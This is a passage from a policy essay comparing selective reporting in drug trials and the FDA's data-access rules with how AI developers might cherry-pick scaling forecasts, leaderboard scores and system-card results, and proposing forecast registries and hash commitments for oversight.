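Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were reported accurately as not positive, compared with 3 of 36 in the older group (4 of 37, or 11%, in the 2022 paper's count).

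Six of the remaining eight trials were never published, and five of those six tested vilazodone. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared in one article that pooled their data and departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out. The pooled result was statistically significant. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials by the planned method, they got an effect of 0.10, which was not statistically significant. The article did report each trial's non-significant result, starting on the fifth page of its results section.

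The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The proportional inflation fell less, from 32% to about 21%, because the newer drugs had smaller effects to begin with. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, and they found no reporting bias for the two drugs approved in 2013.

This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from four drugs, and the cause is uncertain. Public registration of trials became mandatory between the two groups of drugs, but companies also faced lawsuits over hidden antidepressant data and a lot of bad publicity during that period. Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved substantially without the new rules.

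### Two drugs whose full files changed the verdict

A drug can still work even if its benefit has been overstated by a third. The missing data on reboxetine, another antidepressant, mattered more. Many European countries had allowed its sale since 1997, but the US application ultimately failed.

*Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) describes how Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care tried to assess the antidepressant reboxetine. The institute asked the manufacturer, Pfizer, for a list of every trial, including unpublished ones, so that it could choose which full reports it needed. Pfizer would also have to let it publish the data. Pfizer did not supply a complete list. The institute knew from other publications that more trials existed, and its preliminary report concluded that no meaningful assessment was possible.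 After the report came out, Pfizer provided most of the missing information.

The final analysis covered 13 trials with 4,098 patients, and 74% of the patient data was unpublished. Reboxetine beat placebo in the published data. When all the data were included, 43% of patients recovered on reboxetine and 39% on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published trials had overstated the benefit over placebo by 99% to 115%, depending on the measure. About 12% of patients quit reboxetine because of side effects, twice the rate on placebo.

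According to PharmaTimes' *IQWiG analysis slams Pfizer’s antidepressant reboxetine*, Pfizer maintained that the drug works and that it discloses its trial results to regulators worldwide. If it did disclose them, regulators had evidence that doctors and Germany's own assessors lacked. The case matters for proposals to have AI developers disclose evidence confidentially, because such disclosure protects people only if the regulator acts on what it receives.

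Oseltamivir, the flu drug sold as Tamiflu, is a similar but less clear-cut case. Many countries had stockpiled it for a pandemic. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, had found so many discrepancies in the published trials that it stopped using journal articles and turned to clinical study reports, the long documents that companies write for regulators. The manufacturer, Roche, had pledged full reports for ten treatment trials, eight of them never published, according to *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, the protocol for one of Cochrane's reviews. The medical news site MDedge reported that getting the full set took a four-year campaign.

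Cochrane's *Regulatory information on trials of oseltamivir (Tamiflu) and zanamivir (Relenza) for influenza* (2014) drew on 107 of these reports and more than 160,000 pages of regulatory documents. In the 20 oseltamivir trials it analyzed, the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It also caused nausea in about one extra patient in 28. Many of the trials were poorly designed or reported, so even with the full files, reviewers couldn't tell whether the drug prevents complications such as pneumonia. Roche rejected the review, calling its methods "often unclear and inappropriate" in Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*.

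The FDA, which had access to company files, took a sober view of the flu drug. It described the drug's overall performance as "modest" and allowed the company to claim only that the drug treated and prevented flu symptoms. Governments continued to stockpile the drug despite this assessment.

### Changing the question after seeing the answer

Publication bias, where some results are more likely than others to be published, is easier to spot than outcome switching, because a missing trial leaves a gap in the list. In outcome switching, a trial is published with a different main measure from the one chosen at the start, and a reader who has only the article can't tell.

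*Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004), by the Canadian physician An-Wen Chan and colleagues, compared trial protocols, the plans researchers write before a trial begins, with the published articles. Ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. Primary outcomes often changed between protocol and article, and Chan and colleagues found that the changes depended on which results were statistically significant. A later study, *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, found that the odds of being non-significant were about twice as high for incompletely reported results as for fully reported results in the same trial. When asked why they had omitted results on whether a treatment worked, authors commonly cited a lack of space, clinical importance or statistical significance.

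Developers could easily do the same with scaling experiments. A developer could plan to forecast how many cyberattacks its next model will complete from start to finish, dislike the result, and report a forecast of a different hacking score instead. Both measures might be reasonable. An overseer could detect the switch only if the developer had recorded its original choice.

### The closest evidence from AI

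Nobody can repeat Turner's study with AI companies, because no oversight body has a full list of their experiments to compare with what they publish. The closest equivalent so far comes from a public ranking of chatbots.

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and found that companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the site's separate ranking for vision. Google tested ten. The researchers saw no private tests by academic labs.

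Picking the best of many scores produces a bias even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the model's true strength plus some luck, so the highest of N scores has probably had good luck:

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k]

Here s_k is the measured score of any single version and E means the average over many repetitions.

To check this on the real site, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The size of the effect in their simulation is less certain, because in one place the paper reports about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20.

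Arena, the organization that runs the site, disputed much of this. It said the simulated gain depended on an amount of variation that the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and that its own analysis gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. It also argued that the scores of the two identical copies didn't really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. It denied any favoritism, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could use private testing, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, the AI company where most of the paper's authors work.

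Arena is right that the identical copies differed only by luck, which is why choosing the better score is misleading. The margins of error in that test were about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. With several times as many votes per copy, the figure would be nearer Arena's 11. The effect was therefore probably real and well short of 100 points, but still enough to move a model up a few places.

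Arena's best argument is that any luck in the chosen version's score is temporary, because new users vote on it after release and the score drifts back towards its true value. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to cap private versions, for example at three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of 30 April 2026, does neither. Companies may still test several versions and get the results privately, but a model that had a private test carries a "preliminary" score until enough new votes come in. That is a sensible fix for a leaderboard, but it wouldn't help with a scaling forecast, which can only be checked against the finished model, after the developer has already decided whether to train it.

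The Llama 4 episode may have gone beyond one leaderboard. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

There is also evidence against a general problem with companies' published scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks on which at least one leading company had published a score and once from benchmarks on which none had. If companies mostly published flattering scores, or trained their models to do well on those tests, the models should look stronger on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant. This is a reasonable check on finished models, but it can't detect whether a company ran ten private experiments and published only one.

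### What system cards leave out

Companies usually publish a system card, also called a model card, with each major model. It describes the model's abilities, the safety tests and their results. Several audits have examined what is missing from these documents.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that cards often mention outside testers only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. It also cites analyses that found the quality of reporting has declined over time. For chemical and biological risks, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports with a checklist called STREAM. The reports varied a lot between companies, and many gave only basic information about elicitation, so a reader couldn't tell whether a low score reflected the model's limits or a lack of effort in testing. Companies may have left out sample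 questions because the questions could help an attacker.

*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators for discussion of child sexual abuse material. Among the model cards it found, only those for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on the subject. Midjourney and Grok Imagine had no card. The researchers stress that a company may have safeguards it hasn't documented.

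That caveat applies to all of these audits and makes them much weaker evidence than Turner's. They can show that a card lacks a section or a detail, but not that the missing results were worse than the published ones, because the auditors never saw the missing results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively and expresses hope that outside audits and community testing will make this harder, though neither would uncover an unreported training run.

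Better templates would help somewhat. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that anyone who reports a forecast should also give its assumptions, its margin of error and what result would prove it wrong. The study of chemical and biological tests goes further, suggesting that developers publicly register, in advance, examples of evidence that would mean a model is riskier than they expected. This would make it harder for developers to explain away a bad result.

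### Ten fits, three reported

A toy example shows how much selection could distort a scaling forecast without anyone making a false statement. Take the earlier threshold of 60 out of 100 hacking exercises, and a developer that wants to know how much compute it would take to reach it. It has results from a series of small models and has to make some choices. It can keep the smallest model in the fit or drop it as too noisy, draw a straight line or an S-shaped curve, and use scores from a small token budget or a large one. Suppose it tries ten combinations, all of them defensible, and they put the crossing at these levels:

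- 1.0, 2.0, 3.2, 5.0 and 7.9 × 10^26 FLOP
- 1.3, 2.0, 3.2, 5.0 and 10 × 10^27 FLOP

The developer plans a run of 10^27 FLOP. It reports the three fits that put the crossing furthest away.

| | All ten fits | The three reported |
|---|---|---|
| Average crossing (on a logarithmic scale) | 10^27 FLOP | 5.4×10^27 FLOP |
| Highest estimate divided by lowest | 100 | 3.2 |
| Fits in which the planned run crosses the threshold | 5 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

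Reporting only three of the ten fits raises the average crossing by a factor of 5.4. With compute growing fourfold a year, as before, that is nearly 15 months of false reassurance. The hidden disagreement between fits, shown in the second row, may be worse. All ten fits differ by a factor of 100, from which an overseer should be able to see that the developer doesn't really know where the threshold is. The three reported fits roughly agree, so the forecast looks precise as well as reassuring.

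If a developer reports only three of its ten scaling fits, an overseer could check each of the three and find nothing wrong with it. The error lies in how the developer chose them, which the overseer can't see without the other seven. The error also grows with the number of attempts. If the estimates follow a bell curve, reporting the top three of ten raises the average by about one standard deviation, and reporting the top three of thirty raises it by about 1.7. A developer should therefore have to file every fit it tried, or name its main fit before it sees the results, as a drug company names its primary outcome.

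### A bias with no fixed direction

Turner's findings don't carry over to AI directly, because drug companies nearly always want their drugs to look effective and safe. The published literature exaggerated the benefit of all 12 antidepressants, so a skeptical doctor could at least have known to adjust downward. Taking about a quarter off the published benefit would have been right on average.

AI developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their results. A company close to a capability threshold may want its model to look weaker, because crossing the threshold means expensive safeguards or a delay. None of the studies above found a developer doing this, but they had no access to the kind of evidence that would show it. A company may also play down its progress so that rivals don't copy its method or speed up.

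A developer usually wants to look strong to customers and investors, as in the Arena case. *The Benchmark Trap* describes another example. OpenAI promoted its o3 model partly on its score on the FrontierMath benchmark. It had funded the benchmark's creation but did not disclose this until it announced the model. In the toy example, a developer trying to impress investors could report the three nearest crossings instead of the three furthest. The nearest three average 1.8×10^26 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the figure the developer would give to a regulator it wanted to reassure.

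A regulator therefore can't correct what AI companies report by a standard amount. It also can't rely on the biases canceling out across the industry, because it judges one model at a time. Complete files are therefore more valuable for AI than they were for antidepressants.

Because developers have mixed motives, an overseer can learn from comparing what a company tells different audiences. Programming skill and hacking skill overlap heavily, so a developer that forecasts a big jump in programming skill to its investors but almost no jump in hacking skill to its regulator would need to explain the difference. The most trustworthy forecast is probably the one the company used to decide how much to spend on the training run, because slanting it would have cost the company money.

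## What clinical trial registries changed

The FDA had a complete list of trials, but doctors and outside researchers did not, and reformers wanted public registries to provide one. Before a trial starts, its sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) enters it in the registry and names the main outcome it will measure. Getting most sponsors to do this took about 20 years, and many still don't report their results.

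### How registration became compulsory

In 1986 the Australian cancer researcher John Simes showed that using a registry could change a medical conclusion. He pooled the published trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer and found that patients survived longer on a combination of drugs than on a single drug. When he pooled only trials registered in advance, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Simes proposed an international registry of all trials, but he had no power over sponsors, and registration stayed voluntary. According to *Registering transparency*, a history of the World Health Organization's registry platform, supporters of registries had several motives but mostly presented the problem as one of bias.

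In 1997, the US Congress ordered the government to set up a national registry and required sponsors to enter trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. The registry opened in 2000 as ClinicalTrials.gov. The law set no penalty for failing to register a trial, and many companies ignored the requirement.

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil. He accused the company of fraud for running at least five trials in children and teenagers, publishing only one, and withholding results that cast doubt on the drug's benefit and safety. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing and settled that August for $2.5 million. It also agreed to post summaries of its trial results online, which was probably the more important concession. A lawsuit like this can force one company to disclose, but only after someone learns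 that the trials exist.

The editors of leading medical journals had more influence over the industry. In September 2004 they announced that they would not publish any trial that began enrolling patients from July 2005 unless its sponsor had registered it first. Eysenbach (2004), in *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research*, adopted the rule for a journal of internet medicine and launched a free registry for trials that did not fit well in existing ones. Drug companies want their trials in the good journals that doctors read, so they responded within months. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), who worked on ClinicalTrials.gov, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73%. The rise included a backlog, since the editors also wanted sponsors to register trials already under way. Four companies had been filing entries that did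 not properly name the drug, and the share of such entries among industry trials fell from 10% to 2%.

The editors could make sponsors register a trial but couldn't make them reveal its results, because journals can't penalize a sponsor that never submits a paper. Congress tried to fix this in 2007 with the FDA Amendments Act (FDAAA). King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) traces the current disclosure duty to section 801 of that law and a later federal rule. Sponsors of most drug and device trials beyond the earliest phase must register them and post results within a year of completion, and the FDA can fine those that don't. The rule, which took effect in January 2017, clarified which trials the law covered and extended the duty to post results to trials of products the FDA had never approved.

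### Fewer positive results, for uncertain reasons

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 7,000 tries.

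Registration may not have caused the fall in positive results. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so none of the earlier trials could have been in it, which makes the effect of registration almost impossible to separate from the effects of everything else that changed around the same time. Heart patients were getting better routine care by then, which left a new drug less room to help, and researchers may already have tested the most promising treatments. Some trials published soon after 2000 also began well before researchers had to register them. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations, industry co-funding and a shift from placebo to active comparison drugs, and neither accounted for the fall.

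Very large trials also commonly find no benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 of them, and 33 (28%) significantly favored the treatment on the main measure.

A better test compares registered with unregistered trials from the same period. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* did this for new cancer drugs and concluded that registration alone, without a duty to report full results, did not appear to reduce the bias in favor of the new drug. The published results for the newer antidepressants Turner studied were less exaggerated, which is more encouraging, but the same doubt about the cause remains. I would therefore not rely much on registration alone to cure bias. It makes bias easier to detect, but only if the sponsor reports a result and someone compares it with the plan.

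### Missing results and a fine nobody has paid

Many sponsors don't post the trial results they are required to report. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report under the new rule. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and for 41% by the deadline. In 2021 DeVito told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, that sponsors eventually reported results for around 70% of covered trials.

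Five years later the figure had hardly changed. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results posted. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The three counts used different methods, so small differences between them mean little, but none suggests the problem is going away.

According to FDA slides, the agency can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for not correcting a violation within 30 days of a formal notice. It seldom issues these notices. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. In July 2026, the enforcement list on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page showed the same eight and listed no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data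 reporting* (Russo, 2026) adds two letters that the agency sent to Duchesnay and Addex in October. That makes about one formal notice for every 300 trials in the March mailing.

This is frustrating because the notices seem to work. The first went to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021. The company had not answered earlier messages, but it filed its negative results within a day. UAEM, a campaign group for access to medicines, also calls the notices highly successful.

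Sponsors and the FDA disagree about why trial results go missing. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, blame most cases on missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. If they are right, an AI registry should do better, because it would deal with a handful of large companies and a few important training runs a year. An official could phone each company the day after a missed deadline. But the fine would need to be more than $10,000 a day, because a year's delay at that rate costs $3.65 million, which a company training the largest models could easily pay to keep its evidence secret.

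Outsiders have helped enforce the reporting rules. The FDA doesn't publicly track compliance, so a team at Oxford's Bennett Institute does, on a website called *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*. The team can do this only because the registry is public. If an AI register were wholly confidential, nobody outside the overseer could tell whether a company had filed late or whether the overseer had done anything about it. Publishing the date of each entry and whether the developer has reported the result would allow such tracking while keeping the forecast secret.

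### A registry that accepts late entries

Economists set up a registry for randomized trials in 2013, but their duty to register is much weaker than the duty for clinical trials. *Research Registries* (Abrams, Libgober and List, 2020) found that researchers left over 90% of economics trials unregistered. The registry accepts entries at any time, even after a trial has ended, and researchers registered only half of the trials in it before the experiment began. They later added outcome data for about a third of registered studies.

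The entries were also too vague to constrain researchers. About 90% had no detailed analysis plan. Abrams and colleagues read 300 entries that researchers had filed in advance, and even the most precise ones resembled "number of fruits each experimental subject consumes", which doesn't specify the period or the type of fruit. They found working papers for 119 of the 300. Researchers had changed how they constructed a main measure in 10% of cases and highlighted an unregistered measure in 25%. Entries in a sample from ClinicalTrials.gov were somewhat more specific, but researchers kept to their registered measures about equally well in both samples.

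A scaling forecast can be vague in the same way. If a developer forecast only "hacking ability", it could choose almost any test afterwards. A more specific measure, such as "the share of these 100 exercises that the model completes, with these tools and at most 50 million tokens each", would prevent this.

Abrams and colleagues also modeled why researchers register late. A researcher who can wait will look at the result first and register only if it helps. In a simplified version with invented numbers, registering takes 1 unit of effort, a registered success is worth 3, a registered failure is worth nothing, and half of all experiments succeed. A researcher who waits and registers only the successes gains (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average, while one who registers in advance gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Everyone therefore waits, and the registry contains only successes. If the registry stops accepting late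 entries, registering in advance still beats staying out, by 0.5 to 0, so researchers register every experiment.

The ban can also backfire. If the burden of registering is 2 instead of 1, registering in advance loses 0.5 on average, so nobody does it. When Abrams and colleagues fitted their full model to actual registration patterns, a ban increased registrations under several sets of assumptions. They suggest limiting the burden by letting researchers upload the forms they already filled in for ethics review.

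### What would an AI developer register?

Clinical trials suit registration well. They are expensive, have a clear start, and need an ethics committee's approval before the first patient enrolls, so a dated document already exists. Scaling experiments have none of these features. A developer can run thousands of small ones in a week, drop half of them, and change the plan twice without asking anyone outside the company. Developers also don't need journals to publish their work, so editors would have little effect if they refused to publish unregistered experiments.

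The answer depends heavily on what counts as one entry. There are at least three candidates.

| Unit | What the developer files | Likely number of entries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run above a compute level | Size, data and date of each run | Dozens to hundreds of thousands, depending on the level | Misses the small runs or buries the overseer in them |
| Each planned scaling series | Question, model sizes, main measure and main fit | Perhaps dozens a year | The developer decides what counts as a series |
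| The forecast before a large run | Predicted scores with error ranges | A few a year | Leaves out the fits that the developer rejected |

A compute cutoff is the easiest registration rule to write, but it is probably the worst one for scaling evidence. The small models that Meta used to forecast Llama 3's performance took at most 10^22 FLOP each, so a cutoff of 10^23 would have missed them all. A cutoff of 10^19 would have caught nearly all of them, but a developer that planned a run of 5×10^26 FLOP and used 1% of that amount on experiments could do 500,000 runs of 10^19 FLOP. Nobody would read a register that long, and a developer could keep an embarrassing run out of it by stopping the run just short of the cutoff.

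A scaling series is the closest match to a trial. Its registry entry could list the test, the model sizes, the number of training settings to try at each size and the curve the developer will treat as its main fit. This would prevent the selective reporting in the earlier example of ten fits. But research rarely starts as a series. An engineer trains two small models out of curiosity, likes the trend and adds three more. Registering at that point would be too late, but requiring the company to register every idle experiment would turn this option into the first one.

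Registering only the forecast avoids most of these problems. A large training run is expensive, discrete and rare, like a trial, and someone inside the company has to approve it. The developer could take the forecast from its own approval papers, much as Abrams and colleagues propose that economists reuse their ethics forms. The result also shows within months whether the forecast was right. But the overseer doesn't see the evidence behind the forecast. A developer with ten fits can still register the most convenient one, and with only a few large runs a year, the overseer could take several years to notice a pattern.

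*AI Model Registries*, by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, proposes a different unit of registration, the finished model. Developers would register each model before deployment, listing its size, training compute and test results, and those that failed to comply would be fined a percentage of turnover. These fines are better designed than the FDA's. But registering a finished model is too late to record a forecast before the results are known, and the scheme would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

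I think developers should have to register a forecast, with a compute threshold used only to decide which runs need one. They should attach a list of the scaling series and fits they tried, including those they rejected. Inspectors would have to take the list partly on trust, but it would give them something definite to check.

### Are experiments too cheap to register?

Researchers who run experiments on AI agents have also disagreed about the value of registration. Horton and colleagues (2023) doubted that it helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone can run it again. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the low cost is a reason to register, because a researcher can try many versions and report the one that worked without readers being able to tell.

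Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, the tendency for a number someone just saw to pull their next estimate towards it. She tested language models under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data handling. Some combinations showed strong, human-like anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could even have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

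Both arguments apply in part to scaling evidence. Registering each cheap small run would achieve little, as Horton and colleagues would expect. But nobody can repeat the large run 2,430 times and keep the best result, so the searching happens beforehand, among the small runs and the fits. Vaccaro's proposals are useful at that stage. Her template requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before settling on a design. It also lets them register a set of analyses together with a rule for combining the results. A developer could register all ten of its fits this way and commit to reporting their median and range.

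Plans also need room to change. Vaccaro accepts changes that follow a rule written in advance. For example, a developer might register a plan to forecast success on complete cyberattacks, but switch to partial credit if every small model scores zero. That change would then not count as outcome switching.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) splits registration into two steps, which would suit scaling work well. Researchers first register the prediction target, the data and the measure of success. They then register the method after building the model but before seeing the test data. A developer could similarly file the test and the measure before its small training runs, then file the scaling curve and the forecast before the large run.

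Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students try pre-registration for predictive modeling. When asked what they would have done about a disappointing test score, half described steps that could have invalidated the result, such as adjusting the model and retesting it on the same data, even though they had just heard why that is a problem. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, acknowledges in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that people could lie about experiments they had already run, and calls the method "still an honor system".

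### Proving that a forecast came first

A developer that wants to keep its forecast private until the model is released can still use a cryptographic hash to prove later that it made the forecast in time. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that works like a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, and changing one digit in the file changes the whole string unpredictably. It is designed to make it impractical to recover the file from the string or to find a second file with the same string.

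The developer writes its forecast F, adds a long random number r and computes

c = H(F, r)

where H is the hash function. It sends only c to the register, which records the date. After the run, the developer hands over F and r. The overseer computes the hash again, and if the result matches c, the developer hasn't changed the forecast since that date.

The random number, r, prevents a rival from working out the forecast from the hash. Suppose the rest of the file is a standard form and the forecast is a whole number from 0 to 100. Without r, a rival could hash all 101 possible files and see which one matched. With a 256-bit r, there are far too many possibilities to try.

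Several AI papers from 2026 already use hashes to date their plans. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) hashed a numerical prediction with an error range before the data came in. It acknowledges that its timestamps are local records rather than entries in a third-party registry, which weakens the proof because whoever controls the records could backdate them. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) registered its hashed plan with a public registry on 3 November 2026, under an embargo. Under the plan, every claim would become "descriptive only" if the researchers recorded a deviation. They did record one, so the paper gives no verdict on its fourth study.

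A hash proves less than it appears to. It shows that a file existed by a certain date, and the overseer has to establish the rest separately:

- The developer may have filed several forecasts. It could seal 21 of them, at every even score from 40 to 80, and later open whichever came within a point of the result. The register therefore has to number each developer's entries and require it to open all of them.
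- It may already have seen part of the answer. A forecast sealed halfway through training can draw on test scores from the unfinished model, so the overseer needs a reliable start date for the run.
- The sealed forecast may differ from the one that the company's managers used.
- The developer may refuse to open an entry that turned out badly. The rules would have to count that as a failed forecast.

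Honest researchers can address some of this by disclosing what they had already seen. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes preregistration as "a claim about ordering" and lists where its own order was imperfect. The researchers had run two trial comparisons before registering their plan, so they excluded all 99 results involving those pairs of models from their main totals.

A sealed forecast also gives the regulator no warning. If a company predicts that its next model will cross a dangerous threshold but files only a hash of that prediction, the regulator learns of it after the model exists. Hashes are good for checking forecasts against results and for public registers that rivals can read. But a regulator that needs time to prepare has to see the forecast itself, in confidence.

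### Testing a claim on a model that doesn't exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) sets out a procedure to limit p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the result you want. Researchers work out their method on current models, register it along with the kinds of future model that qualify, and then run the real test on the first qualifying model to come out. Nobody has data from that model when the method is registered, so researchers can't fit their claim to it.

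To test how well this works, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with nothing to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two daily food diaries had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. The researchers tried 11 prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a false finding as a hack if it passed a fixed threshold. The hack failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. They also registered the experiment in March 2026 and waited for the next model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

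The diary result suggests that the procedure is good at removing lucky results, but it doesn't show much about whether the procedure stops a trick that really works. The threshold was 53% on 100 pairs of diaries, which a model guessing at random would reach about 31% of the time. If every hack had been pure luck, about 69% would have failed on the next model anyway, close to the 72.7% the researchers measured.

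A researcher who registered on a random day would typically have waited only about 10 days for a new model. Researchers also had no control over which model came next, whereas an AI developer forecasting its own model controls nearly everything about it. The developer can delay the run, change the training data, or drop the project and call the next attempt something else. When Thomas and colleagues limited the test to models from a single company, the procedure still blocked at least half of the hacks, but the samples were small.

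Thomas and colleagues advise writing the list of qualifying models so precisely that an outsider could apply it to any new release. A scaling forecast needs to identify its run just as precisely, including planned compute and start date. If the developer changes the plan, it should file a dated amendment and leave the original in place. If it abandons the run, the forecast should stay on the register, marked as untested, with the reason. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) includes a similar record, a table of hashed plans and their outcomes that lists one experiment queued in August 2026 as "not run".

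## How the FDA obtains and checks company data

The FDA gets much more from companies than a trial registry does, including data on individual patients, because a company can't sell a new drug in the US without the agency's approval. Under a 1938 law, companies had to show that a drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the FDA didn't object by a deadline. Congress tightened the law in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the US. Companies then also had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and they had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

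### From animal tests to the pharmacy

A company that has tested a new painkiller only in animals must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA before testing it in people. The requirement is in part 312 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the current text is online in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*. The application includes the company's animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The company may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a hold.

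Once people are taking the drug, the company has to report possible serious side effects quickly. Under eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, it has 7 days from first receiving the information to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. It has 15 days to report other serious and unexpected reactions, but those days start only when the company decides that the case qualifies, which leaves some room for delay. In a trial of elderly patients, the company doesn't have to report every heart attack, since some would happen anyway, but it must report them if they turn out to be more common among patients on the drug than in a comparison group.

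Filing a report does not count as admitting that the drug caused the harm. An AI rule could include the same protection, because without it a developer's lawyers would have a reason to advise against reporting.

If the trials go well, the company files a new drug application (NDA) under part 314. eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA* has a long list of required contents, and these are the most relevant to scaling evidence:

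- Reports of every study of the drug that the company sponsored. Controlled trials that it abandoned count too, and for those it sends the original plan and a short account of the results.
- Data on each patient in the main trials, except tables that the FDA has agreed in advance it doesn't need.
- The full record form for every patient who died during a study or left because of a bad reaction, whether or not anyone blames the drug.
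- The statistical analyses and the documentation behind them.
- New safety information four months after filing, and again whenever the FDA asks.

The abandoned trials are the closest match to an AI developer's failed fits, and the company has to include them without being asked. If reviewers want more data and the company takes longer than 30 days to send it, the FDA may extend the review. An extension delays sales, so the FDA rarely needs to threaten a fine.

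The duties continue after approval. Part 314 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Applications for FDA Approval to Market a New Drug* (2018), requires companies to report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days and to file regular safety reports. Companies also report each year how much of the drug they distributed, which helps the agency judge whether 50 reports of liver damage, for example, is a high number for the amount distributed.

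### Redoing the company's work

An FDA statistician can use the patient data to check the company's analysis. The statistician can recalculate the main result according to the original plan, and can change how patients who dropped out are counted to see whether the benefit remains. For trials that began after December 2016, companies must submit the data in standard formats, so reviewers can run the same software on every application.

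A reviewer who has the complete dataset can reach a different conclusion from someone who reads only the published article. The article on a trial of the painkiller celecoxib reported fewer ulcers than with other painkillers after six months. *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that the article's authors already had the full 12 months of data, which showed no advantage.

The FDA can also test the drug. If the agency asks, an applicant must send four samples, each large enough for the agency to run every test in the application three times.

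Data are sometimes false before they reach the company. Part 312 gives FDA inspectors access to the records of sponsors and trial doctors, so they can compare the submitted numbers with patients' charts. In 2002 inspectors visited an Alabama doctor who had enrolled more than 400 patients in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek and found signs of fraud. The doctor later went to prison. Inspectors can't visit every site, so they tend to pick those with many patients or odd results.

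### Who may see the file

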